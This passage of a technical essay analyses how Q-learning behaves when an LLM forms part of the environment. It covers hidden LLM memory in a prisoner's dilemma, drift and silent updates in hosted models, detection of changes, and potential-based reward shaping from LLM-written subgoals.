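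A memoryless LLM that cooperates at random half of the time would produce the same estimates. They would be correct for that LLM, and defecting really would be worth 30. It is impossible to tell from the estimates alone whether the LLM is acting at random or remembering the interaction.

| LLM | What the learner sees | How the learner explores | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting | Long-run value of the learned policy |
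|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no memory | Nothing | Random move each round | 28.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Copies last move | Nothing | Random move each round | 28.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Copies last move | Nothing | Cooperates in 90% of rounds | 44.1 | 46 | 10 |
| Copies last move | Nothing | Holds each random move for two rounds | 22.5 | 22.25 | 30 |
| Copies last move | Its own last move, here cooperation | Any rule that covers both moves in both states | 30 | 29.3 | 30 |

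If the learner holds each move for two rounds, its preference switches from defection to cooperation. When it picks a new move every round, the LLM retaliates one round after a defection, and that retaliation is equally likely to meet either move. When the learner holds its move, the second defection in each pair meets the LLM's retaliation for the first. The average reward is then 2 for defection and 2.25 for cooperation. The table of estimates still has just one entry for each move, so the change comes entirely from the behaviour policy.

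### When the estimates settle, and on what

The theorem by Kara and Yüksel that covered the alternating intercom also covers these cases. They give ergodicity as a sufficient condition for the theorem, meaning that averages over a single long run approach fixed values. Every state-action pair must also take up a positive share of the run. As they note, this requirement restricts exploration more than the standard theorem does.

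Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, work out what the limit is when the behaviour policy is fixed and depends only on what the learner sees. Let $\zeta(m|s)$ be the long-run share of the time that the memory contains $m$ when the learner sees $s$. The estimates solve the Bellman equation of an MDP with

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_m \zeta(m|s)\,r(s,m,a), \qquad \bar P(s'|s,a) = \sum_m \zeta(m|s)\,P(s'|s,m,a).$$

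Unlike $Q^*$ in an ordinary MDP, this limit depends on how the learner explores, because exploration affects the LLM's memory and therefore $\zeta$. Even an adviser that only suggests actions can now change the final estimates.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same kind of equation without assuming a POMDP. The result also requires a fixed, randomised behaviour policy, and the influence of the distant past must fade. An LLM that responds only to a finite window of recent rounds meets that last requirement.

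Most practical learners violate the first requirement because they increasingly follow their own estimates. Suppose the learner with no state starts choosing the move with the higher estimate, except in 10% of rounds, when it moves at random. It and the LLM now each cooperate in only 5% of rounds, and the estimates fall to 12 for defection and 10.95 for cooperation. Defection still ranks higher. In another environment, the new averages could reverse the ranking, which would change the learner's behaviour again. These theorems do not guarantee that such a process settles.

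A frozen LLM can also violate ergodicity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests LLMs against 13 deterministic strategies, any of which an LLM could itself follow. One is soft majority, which cooperates if the opponent has cooperated more than half of the time. If the learner picks moves at random with equal probability, its cooperations minus its defections form a symmetric random walk. An LLM playing soft majority cooperates when this walk is above zero, and the share of time the walk spends there never converges. The average rewards therefore don't converge either, and the learner's estimates keep changing even though the LLM is frozen.

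Another is grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. The averages converge, but a learner that explores soon defects and never sees the LLM cooperate again. Even a learner that can see whether the LLM is retaliating visits the cooperative state only finitely often, so the proof's coverage condition fails and the learner can't learn that state's value.

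### How good the limiting policy is

Chandak and colleagues bound the error of the estimates. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that knowing the full history would change the predicted probability of any event at the next observation by at most $\varepsilon$. The learner's estimates then differ from the values of the best policy that uses the full history by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

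With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $100\varepsilon$. Against the copying LLM, the learner with no state assigns each LLM move a probability of 0.5, but the history determines the move exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the bound is 50. Values on this scale cannot exceed 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. A bound of 1 would require $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The learner can reduce the error by using its last $N$ observations and actions as its state. Kara and Yüksel illustrate this with a machine whose breakdowns tend to come in runs. A Q-learner that sees only whether the machine is working learns a policy with a discounted cost of about 1.66. Also seeing the machine's previous condition lowers the cost to about 1.59, even though the two observations don't form a Markov state.

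How long the window has to be depends on filter stability. A filter is a running set of probabilities for the hidden state, updated after each observation. Imagine two observers who start with different beliefs about what the LLM remembers and then watch the same interaction. If their beliefs come to agree, the filter is stable, and recent observations can replace the full history. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, prove that Q-learning with a finite window is near-optimal if the observers come to agree quickly enough. Under explicit conditions, the error falls exponentially as the window grows. Their bound on the expected loss is

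$$\frac{2\,\|c\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t,$$

where $\|c\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest payoff. $L_t$ is the largest expected disagreement between two observers after both have watched a window of length $N$ that begins at time $t$. One starts with the correct belief, and the other starts with the long-run distribution of the hidden state. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a constant disagreement $L$, the bound is $1000L$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 therefore takes an $L$ of 0.001 or less. Against the copying LLM, a single past move reveals the whole memory, so a window of one round gives $L = 0$.

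A filter can be stable because the hidden state changes so randomly that old differences disappear, or because observations reveal enough about that state. For an LLM, this could mean that new notes soon replace old ones, or that its replies show what its notes contain. But suppose the robot hears from the LLM on the intercom on Monday which of two codes will open the door on Friday, and nothing it observes in between indicates the code. A learner whose window reaches back only to Thursday can still converge, but its policy will be no better than guessing the code.

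### Learning to act without a memory

Some learners must use a reactive policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. Finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) shows that a small change to Q-learning solves a large class of cases. In the modified algorithm, Committed Q-learning, the learner picks an action when a new observation appears and repeats it until the observation changes.

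They test it in a corridor whose cells all look the same and where the best policy is to keep walking right. Over 1,000 random seeds, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while Committed Q-learning quickly found the best policy. The cells have different values, so no single estimate is correct for all of them. Commitment makes the estimate converge to the value of entering the corridor, which the learner needs to decide whether to enter.

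The proof relies on an assumption that Eberhard and colleagues call rewire-robustness. Several hidden states can produce the same observation, and the learner may enter that group of states through different members. Rewire-robustness requires that if we change which of the existing entry states each route leads to, the best policy for the altered environment is also best in the original. This is weaker than the earlier assumption that all hidden states with the same observation have the same optimal values. With an LLM, the hidden states are the possible contents of its memory. The door code example violates rewire-robustness because the right action on Friday depends on which code the LLM gave on Monday. The standard version of this problem is a maze with a signal at the entrance and a turn at the end. Eberhard and colleagues restore rewire-robustness in the maze by storing the first observation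 alongside the current one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner with no state would hold one move for a whole game. Suppose that, instead of discounting, each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and the LLM opens every game by cooperating. Cooperation earns 3 a round. Defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 1.4 a round over the expected ten rounds. The learner's estimates become 30 for cooperation and 28.4 for defection, so it cooperates. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because it requires the reward to depend only on the learner's next observation, but the calculation shows the same effect.

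When part of the state is hidden, the best reactive policy may also be random. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the convergence result to versions of Q-learning that add a penalty or bonus based on the policy, such as a bonus for randomness. These versions usually learn random policies. The behaviour policy still has to be fixed, and the limit still depends on it.

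### What the remedies require of the LLM

The most direct remedy is to limit the LLM's prompt to the last $K$ rounds, with no notes, summaries or retrieved text that carry information from further back. A learner that sees the same $K$ rounds then faces an ordinary finite MDP. The ten-round window in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories of both players' moves. Giving the learner a shorter window makes its table smaller but introduces some error, which filter stability can limit.

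A bounded context makes grim trigger reversible, but learning to reverse it is still hard. If the LLM retaliates only while a defection remains in its ten-round window, the learner can end the retaliation by cooperating ten times in a row. Doing so yields a discounted return of $0.9^{10} \times 30 = 10.46$, barely more than the 10 from defecting forever. A learner that explores at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of cooperating in all ten rounds of a given stretch.

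Periodic resets solve the coverage problem more quickly. Every new game against a grim-trigger LLM starts with cooperation, so the learner can keep visiting that state. The reset has to erase the transcript, the LLM's notes and any store of past sessions that the LLM can search. But resets don't make the memory visible during a game, and very frequent resets change the problem. If engineers reset the tit-for-tat LLM after every round, it always cooperates, because that is its opening move. Defecting is then worth 50, and the learner is right to defect. If the LLM later keeps its memory, the same policy is worth 14 from the start of a game.

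Resets on a fixed schedule also let the learner use its position in the cycle as part of its state. Sinha and colleagues study a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table for each position. In one of their examples, a policy with full information is worth 10, and the best deterministic policy that ignores the time is worth 4.02. Deterministic policies that repeat every three steps can reach 7.48, and those that repeat every nine can reach 9.61. Longer cycles aren't always better, since policies that repeat every four steps reach only 6.18. Tracking the position helps when the hidden memory follows a schedule, but not with the copying LLM, whose memory depends on the learner's last move.

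The third option is to expose the memory to the learner. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner's own program already has its last move. Even the last payoff is enough, since 5 or 1 means the learner defected and 3 or 0 means it cooperated. Free-form notes are harder to expose. Their full text creates far too many states for a table, so someone has to choose a summary that keeps what affects the LLM's later responses.

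Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, treat the choice of summary as an optimisation problem. Their method collects data under a fixed behaviour policy and runs a smoothed form of Q-learning on each candidate summary. It then tests the resulting policy in the real environment and uses the score to choose the next candidate. They prove that the estimates converge for each candidate, but the policy may still be suboptimal for two reasons. The first is smoothing, which causes a loss of at most $\tau \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the amount of smoothing and $|A|$ is the number of actions. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.69, and the designer can reduce it by lowering $\tau$. The second is the summary itself, which causes a loss with no general bound, although filter stability can provide one in a POMDP.

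For the search over summaries, Velicheti and colleagues prove that one method converges to a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and that another eventually finds the best mixture of a given set of summary rules. These results also assume a POMDP. With an LLM, the search would need the LLM's memory mechanism to stay fixed throughout and fresh test episodes for every candidate.

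A learner could instead feed the exposed memory into a function with adjustable weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies the linear case. Estimating the value of one fixed policy converges if the process is ergodic and its dependence on the past fades quickly enough. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only in special cases, such as when the averaged rewards and transitions are exactly linear in the chosen features, or when the features just sort situations into groups, which amounts to using a table again.

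Exposing the LLM's memory to the learner also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the LLM. A rival seller, for example, has little reason to reveal its pricing model's memory, so the learner would have to rely on a window of the prices it can observe.

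## A hosted model that its provider updates

Only someone who controls an LLM's weights can freeze them. Many engineers use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and answers requests through an application programming interface (API). The provider can install a new version, change the instructions that precede every prompt, or accidentally introduce a fault. These events change the learner's transition kernel, even though they don't depend on the learner.

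### Documented changes

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers a model without replacing it, from product drift, in which the provider removes the model or puts another one behind the same name.

Anthropic's Claude models showed version drift in August and September 2025. After users complained about poor answers, Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), confirmed that the problems had several causes. InfoQ (2025) lists three: a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output of three models for several days, and a compiler bug that affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

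The software around a model can change too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool Claude Code and two related products. One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The API was unaffected, so the environment would have changed for a learner that consulted Claude through the coding tool but not for one that called the API directly.

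*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how common such changes are. It monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The changes are unconfirmed partly because two providers declined to share details. Of the 37, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so public weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. The chance of a detected change on an endpoint averaged about 1% per week. There would usually be none during a short training run, but one could easily occur during a run of several months.

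### From the model's drift to the learner's kernel

Let $\mu$ be a fixed reference policy for the LLM and $\mu_t$ its actual policy at step $t$. Define the drift $\eta$ as the largest value, over all states, of

$$\sum_b |\mu_t(b|s) - \mu(b|s)|.$$

Here $b$ is the LLM's response in the form the environment acts on. If an update makes the LLM on the intercom more polite but leaves its chance of buzzing the door open unchanged, the drift is zero.

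The learner's kernel averages over $b$, so it can't change by more than the LLM's policy does:

$$\sum_{s'} |P_t(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)| \le \sum_b |\mu_t(b|s) - \mu(b|s)| \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b) \le \eta.$$

The last step holds because the next-state probabilities sum to 1. Similarly, the average reward changes by at most $R\eta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward.

Suppose an update raises the LLM's chance of buzzing from 0.25 to 0.30. Its chance of ignoring the call falls by the same amount, so the drift is 0.1. The door now opens with probability 0.34 instead of 0.3, which changes the kernel by 0.08 in summed absolute probability. The kernel changes by less than the drift because the door sometimes opens without a buzz and sometimes stays shut despite one.

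If each of a learner's requests had a 16% chance of reaching the wrong server during the 2025 routing error, the LLM's policy would have been $0.84\mu + 0.16\nu$, where $\nu$ is the wrong server's policy. Two policies can differ by at most 2 in summed absolute probability, so the drift would have been at most 0.32. If an update shifts the probabilities for each token by 0.005 by the same measure, the shifts can add up to a drift of 0.1 over a 20-token response.

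### Two theorems about bounded drift

Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, studied Q-learning in an environment that keeps changing but never strays far from a fixed one. An ε-MDP is a sequence of MDPs that differ only in their transition kernels, all of which stay within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel of a base MDP. In a section of the paper called *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, they prove that the estimates eventually stay within

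$$\frac{2\gamma M\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of the base MDP's $Q^*$, where $M$ is the difference between the highest and lowest entries of $Q^*$. The proof pairs each actual next state with one that the base MDP could have produced. The two agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and when they differ, the target is off by at most $\gamma M$. The average error in a target is therefore at most $\gamma M\varepsilon$. Since later targets build on earlier estimates, this error can grow, but only by a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$.

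Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, let the rewards change as well. In an (ε,δ)-MDP, the limits on the changes also have to hold only in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|P_t - P\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \limsup_{t\to\infty}\|r_t - r\| \le \delta.$$

The distance between kernels is the largest summed absolute difference for any state and action, and the distance between rewards is the largest difference in any entry. With the usual decreasing step sizes and full coverage, Q-learning's estimates end up within $\kappa$ of the base values, where

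$$\kappa = \frac{4d}{1-\gamma}, \qquad d = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The quantity $d$ limits how far the correct values of the current MDP can be from those of the base MDP.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a drift of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both at most 0.1, which gives $d = 9 + 1 = 10$ and $\kappa = 400$. But no value in this environment can exceed $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the theorem guarantees nothing new.

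To bring $\kappa$ down to 1, the drift would have to be at most 0.00025, which engineers could hardly verify. For an LLM with two possible responses, neither probability could move by more than 0.000125. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error that small takes about 16 million calls, and the engineers would have to repeat this for every state.

The formula has given similar results in a real application. In *Distributed Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rahili, Riviere and Chung (2020) fitted an MDP for taxi routing to a month of trips in Chicago, then added one more day of trips and measured how much the model changed. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 25.4$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $R = 128.6$, they obtained $\kappa = 12{,}828$ and $d = 641.4$, where the largest possible value of $d$ was about 643.

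Rahili and colleagues conclude that a fixed model isn't enough and that the taxis must track changes. That may be true, but the bound doesn't show it, because an upper limit 20 times the largest possible value is compatible with any actual error, including zero. In their simulation, the adaptive learner earned an average of \$12.03 per trip, compared with \$10.52 for a rule that considered only the immediate reward. The other rule they tested, which picked the nearest customer, didn't plan ahead either, so the gain could have come from planning rather than from tracking changes.

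### Why the bound is so large

Most of the 400 comes from the method of proof. Csáji and Monostori first bound the distance between the correct values of two MDPs, which already includes the effect of drift on all future rewards. They then multiply this bound by $4/(1-\gamma)$, which in effect counts those future rewards a second time.

Analyzing one update at a time gives a tighter bound. When the LLM changes, the bound on the error after an update contains the extra term $\|T_t Q^* - Q^*\|$. Let $c$ be its largest long-run value. If the error eventually stays below some number $D$, further updates push it towards $\gamma D + c$ or less. Repeating this argument shows that the long-run error is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. In the worked example, $c$ is at most 1, so the bound is 10 instead of 400.

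Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, prove a result of the same form for a related problem. Their learner sets hotel prices and uses a fixed, slightly wrong model to predict how later cancellations and booking changes will affect revenue. The learner's value estimates end up within a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct values, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's error.

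The table compares the three bounds when only the transition kernel changes. The robot has $\gamma = 0.5$, and its LLM's chance of buzzing stays between 0.2 and 0.3 across updates, with 0.25 as the reference.

| | Any task with $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards from 0 to 1 and kernel drift of 0.1 | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 bound | 360 | 12.8 |
| 2002 bound | 18 | 1.41 |
| Bound from a single update | 9 | 0.32 |
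| Largest value | 10 | 12 |

For the robot, sorting is worth 0.8 more than trying the door, so errors below 0.4 can't change its choice. Only the bound of 0.32 guarantees that it will keep making the right choice. To calculate that bound, engineers would have to know or estimate the robot's actual values.

In the general case, even the tightest of these bounds is nearly as large as the largest value, partly because long horizons are sensitive to drift. Suppose a learner can get a reward of 1 at every step forever, which gives a value of 10. After an update, there is a 5% chance at each step that the LLM ends these rewards for good. The drift is only 0.1, but the value falls to $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95) = 6.9$.

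Csáji and Monostori also tested a changing environment, using Sarsa in 1,000 random grid worlds with mines to avoid and a goal to reach. At each step, the agent moved in a random direction with a probability that changed from step to step. When this probability could be as high as 0.5, the average total cost rose from −55.5 to −16.7 (lower is better). When the costs could vary by up to 50 in either direction, the average rose only to −42.7. They conclude that changes in the transitions do more damage than changes in the costs. But the program seems to have drawn each new probability independently of the last. If so, averaging over the draws gives a fixed kernel, and the experiment measured how much a more random world raises the total cost but didn't test how drift affects learning.

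### When the drift dies out

The bound $\kappa$ is proportional to the drift, so the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero. The drift doesn't have to be zero from the start, because the definition of an (ε,δ)-MDP concerns only the long run. A provider can replace its model several times during training, and the learner will still converge to the correct values for the last version if nothing changes after that. A temporary fault doesn't affect the limit either.

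The theorem requires the LLM's policy to approach a fixed one, and shrinking updates alone don't guarantee this. If the $n$th update moves the LLM's chance of buzzing by $1/n$, the changes add up to infinity, and the probability can move back and forth forever. Changes of at most $1/n^2$ have a finite sum, so the policy must approach a fixed one.

If the drift never dies out, the bound depends on the choice of base MDP. If the provider keeps alternating between two versions, a reference policy halfway between them halves the drift. The proof requires only that the noise in each update average to zero given the history so far, so it also seems to allow changes caused by the learner, provided they stay within the same limits.

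### Switching among a few versions

The small-drift assumption poorly describes a provider that switches between very different versions. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) studies an environment that switches among a finite number of MDPs, which can differ by any amount. The learner can't see which one is active. The switches follow a Markov chain, so the next MDP depends only on the current one, not on anything the learner does. A provider that chose versions based on the learner's prompts or feedback would violate this condition.

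Let $\pi(e)$ be the long-run share of time for which version $e$ is active. Amiri and Magnússon's theorem says that Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy converges to the optimal values of the averaged environment,

$$\bar P(s'|s,a) = \sum_e \pi(e)\,P_e(s'|s,a),$$

with the rewards averaged in the same way. The learner must take every action in every state under every version infinitely often.

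If the provider picks a version at random for each request, the environment is again the induced MDP. If versions persist, the proof has a gap because it treats the next state and the next version as independent given the current state. That independence holds only if each version is a fresh draw or all versions have the same transition kernel.

Suppose the LLM in the robot example alternates between a version that buzzes 75% of the time and one that buzzes 25% of the time, each active half of the time, for long stretches. In the averaged environment, the door opens with probability 0.5, and both actions are worth 4. But a robot that picks its actions at random gets inside more often under the first version, so it spends less time outside trying the door, and only 46% of its tries happen under that version. The door therefore opens on 48.4% of tries, and the estimated value of trying it settles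 at 3.94. The correct average for each state weights each version by the share of the learner's time in that state during which the version is active, as in Sinha and colleagues' result for hidden memory.

Even when the theorem applies, the learned policy is optimal only for the average, as with the alternating intercom. If each version stays active long enough, a robot that knew the current version could try the door under the first version and get about 5.19, compared with 4 from always sorting.

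Amiri and Magnússon argue that a learner can't identify the active version, and prove that no method does better than guessing in the worst case, where all versions have identical transition kernels and the method can't observe the rewards. A learner has a better chance of telling the versions apart when they differ noticeably, as they do for the robot.

### Step sizes after an abrupt update

The theorems about drift describe where the estimates end up, but not how long the estimates take to recover from a sudden change. The recovery time depends mainly on the step size. Suppose the robot has tried the door 1,000 times when an update raises the LLM's chance of buzzing from 0.25 to 0.75, which lifts the average target from 3.2 to 4.8, as before. The robot should switch to the door once its estimate for the door passes 4. Until then, it picks a random action on 10% of its decisions outside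 and otherwise sorts, so it tries the door on only 5% of them.

| Step size | Tries of the door before its average estimate reaches 4 | Decisions outside | Typical error from noise before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 1,380 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 140 | 0.42 |

With a step size of $1/n$, the estimate is a plain average of all targets so far, so the robot needs as many new tries as it had old ones. With a constant step size, the weight of old data shrinks at a steady rate, but the estimate remains permanently noisy. At 0.1, the noise is large enough to make the robot occasionally prefer the wrong action even if nothing changes. Amiri and Magnússon saw a milder version of this effect in a simulated wireless network, where estimates with a constant step size of 0.01 settled into a small region around the correct values and stayed there. The 2002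 and 2008 theorems also don't cover constant step sizes.

Rahili and colleagues adjust the step size automatically. If an estimate is wrong by $x$ and its targets have variance $\sigma^2$, the step size that minimises the expected squared error after the next update is

$$\alpha = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Just after the update, the robot's estimate for the door is off by 1.6 and $\sigma^2$ is 3.36, so the best step size is 0.43. Once the error has shrunk to 0.1, the best step size is 0.003. The learner doesn't know $x$ or $\sigma^2$, so the algorithm estimates the best step size from moving averages of recent errors. Rahili and colleagues assume that the variance stays the same when the environment changes. That happens to be true for the robot, but an update that made an LLM more erratic would violate the assumption.

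Engineers can also restart the step sizes or erase the estimates by hand after an update. Csáji and Monostori tested erasing the estimates in a scheduling problem with 20 machines. They found that after a disruption partway through learning, such as a machine breakdown, keeping the old estimates worked much better than starting again. Restarting a $1/n$ schedule at $n = 1$ partly defeats the purpose of keeping them, because the first step size is 1 and the first new target completely replaces the old entry. Restarting at a step size of 0.1 keeps more of what the learner knew. Neither restarting the step sizes nor erasing the estimates removes old transitions from a replay buffer.

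### Detecting an update

A learner with decreasing step sizes can restart them only if it knows that something has changed, and providers often make changes without telling users, as the studies reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026) found. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, add an alarm to Q-learning. After the learner has settled on a policy, the program records the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its rewards. To detect an increase, it then updates a running score after each reward $R_n$:

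$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + R_n - \mu_0 - k\sigma_0\}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how much of an increase to ignore. Normal rewards keep the score near zero, while a lasting increase makes it climb until it crosses a threshold. The program then resets the estimates, step size and exploration rate. A second score detects decreases in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse that orders stock each day. When average demand fell from 4 units a day to 1.8, the alarm took an average of 228 days to sound if the learner kept following its learned policy, but only 96 days if it kept the warehouse full. In one test where demand rose from 2 to 4, the delays were 175 and 19 days. A warehouse that keeps little stock sells out, so the learner can't observe how much more it could have sold.

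The robot has an extreme form of the same problem. Sorting parcels always earns 2, whatever the LLM on the intercom does, so the robot has to keep trying the door to learn whether it has become the better choice. If it only sorts, it will never find out.

Keeping the warehouse full costs money, so Chen and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds. The learner follows its usual policy until the score crosses the lower one, then fills the warehouse until the score either falls back or sets off the alarm. This version earned more overall than the single-threshold one, and both had false alarms in about 1% of runs. The experiments involved a single change, after the learner had had time to converge. If the learner were still improving, its rising rewards could set off the alarm. The alarm can also miss an update that leaves the average reward under the current policy unchanged.

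Engineers can avoid some of these problems by testing the LLM directly. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* repeatedly requests one token and compares the probabilities the API reports. It separated changed models from unchanged ones better than two earlier methods, scoring 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the provider doesn't report probabilities, *You've Changed* (2025) offers a statistical test that compares samples of generated text. Both methods detect that a model has changed, but the change may not matter to the learner. For the robot, engineers could send the LLM its usual intercom calls and count how often it buzzes. About 2,500 calls are enough to estimate that frequency to within roughly one percentage point.

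*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running such tests before adopting an update. Automatic checks would compare the new version with set standards and, if it failed any, block it until someone had reviewed the failure. This would keep the LLM's policy fixed between approved updates, and engineers could restart the learner's step sizes whenever they approved one. The approach works only while the provider keeps the old version available, and it can't prevent a serving fault in a version that has already passed.

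## A planner that sets subgoals and scores progress

An LLM can also supply part of the learner's reward, which is most useful when the task itself rarely gives any. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and nothing along the way may wander for a long time before its first delivery. If an LLM rewards it for getting closer, it can learn from every step. But the learner may then pursue the LLM's rewards at the expense of the task.

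*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes a design meant to rule this out. An LLM reads the task and a short description of the current state, then writes a plan of up to 12 subgoals, such as "pick up the key". The learner works on one subgoal at a time and moves on when a check, run after each step, finds it complete. The LLM writes a new plan at regular intervals, or when the learner has spent too long on one subgoal. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how close the learner is to completing the current subgoal, and the program converts these scores into extra reward.

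The learner sees the current subgoal $g$ as well as the state $s$. Hounwanou and colleagues call the resulting problem a goal-augmented MDP. Its states are the pairs $(s,g)$, and its kernel is

$$P(s',g' \mid s,g,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,P^G(g' \mid s,g,s'),$$

where $P^G$ gives the probability of each next subgoal. This is almost the kernel of a learner that sees an LLM's hints, except that the next subgoal can also depend on the current one. The more important difference is that the LLM now affects the reward.

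### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which a learner rewarded for progress rode a bicycle in circles, collecting more rewards without reaching its goal.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

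$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state is added when the learner arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. This leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the program has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the learner does. The correct values become $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and since the value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, the best action stays the same.

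The delivery robot's best policy is to sort parcels, which is worth 4. If an LLM adds a plain bonus of 3 each time the robot gets inside, always trying the door becomes worth 4.17, and the robot learns the wrong policy. A potential of 6 inside and 0 outside gives the same bonus when the robot enters, because $0.5 \times 6 - 0 = 3$. When the robot leaves one step later, the potential gives a penalty of $0.5 \times 0 - 6 = -6$, which is worth −3 after discounting. The bonus and penalty cancel, so always trying the door is worth 2.61, as it was without shaping.

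Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the task's reward, no other change that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment.

As long as $\Phi$ stays fixed, so do the shaped rewards, and Q-learning's convergence theorem applies with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ as the limit. Bahrpeyma also describes Wiewiora's 2003 result that a tabular Q-learner with shaping whose entries start at 0 behaves just like one without shaping whose entries start at $\Phi(s)$, if its choices depend only on the differences between the entries in a state. Poor potentials are therefore no worse than poor starting values, which a learner that keeps exploring can overcome.

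### The claim about wrong scores

Hounwanou and colleagues use $\Phi(s,g) = c \times \text{score}$ as the potential, where $c$ is a positive constant. Their extra reward is

$$F(s,g,s') = \gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

They claim that the LLM's scores can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing the set of best policies. Systems in which an LLM writes the reward function as code have no such guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-written rewards in a grid world where the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. The learner walked in circles to collect this reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

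The claim is right that $\Phi$ doesn't have to measure progress accurately, because the telescoping argument doesn't require it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes the same point about potentials from a model trained on images and text. But the proof still fails, for a reason related to the subgoal.

### What happens when the subgoal changes

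The formula contains the old subgoal $g$ in both terms, and so does the published algorithm. Suppose the learner completes subgoal $g_{t-1}$ on reaching $s_t$, and $g_t$ becomes the current subgoal. The reward for arriving contains $\Phi(s_t,g_{t-1})$, but the reward for leaving contains $\Phi(s_t,g_t)$, so the two no longer cancel. The full sum is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,g_{T-1}) - \Phi(s_0,g_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_t,g_{t-1}) - \Phi(s_t,g_t)\big].$$

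The proof omits the last sum. Each term in that sum is zero while the subgoal stays the same, but usually not when the subgoal changes. Hounwanou and colleagues write that the rule for choosing subgoals doesn't affect the argument, which would be true only if these terms were always zero.

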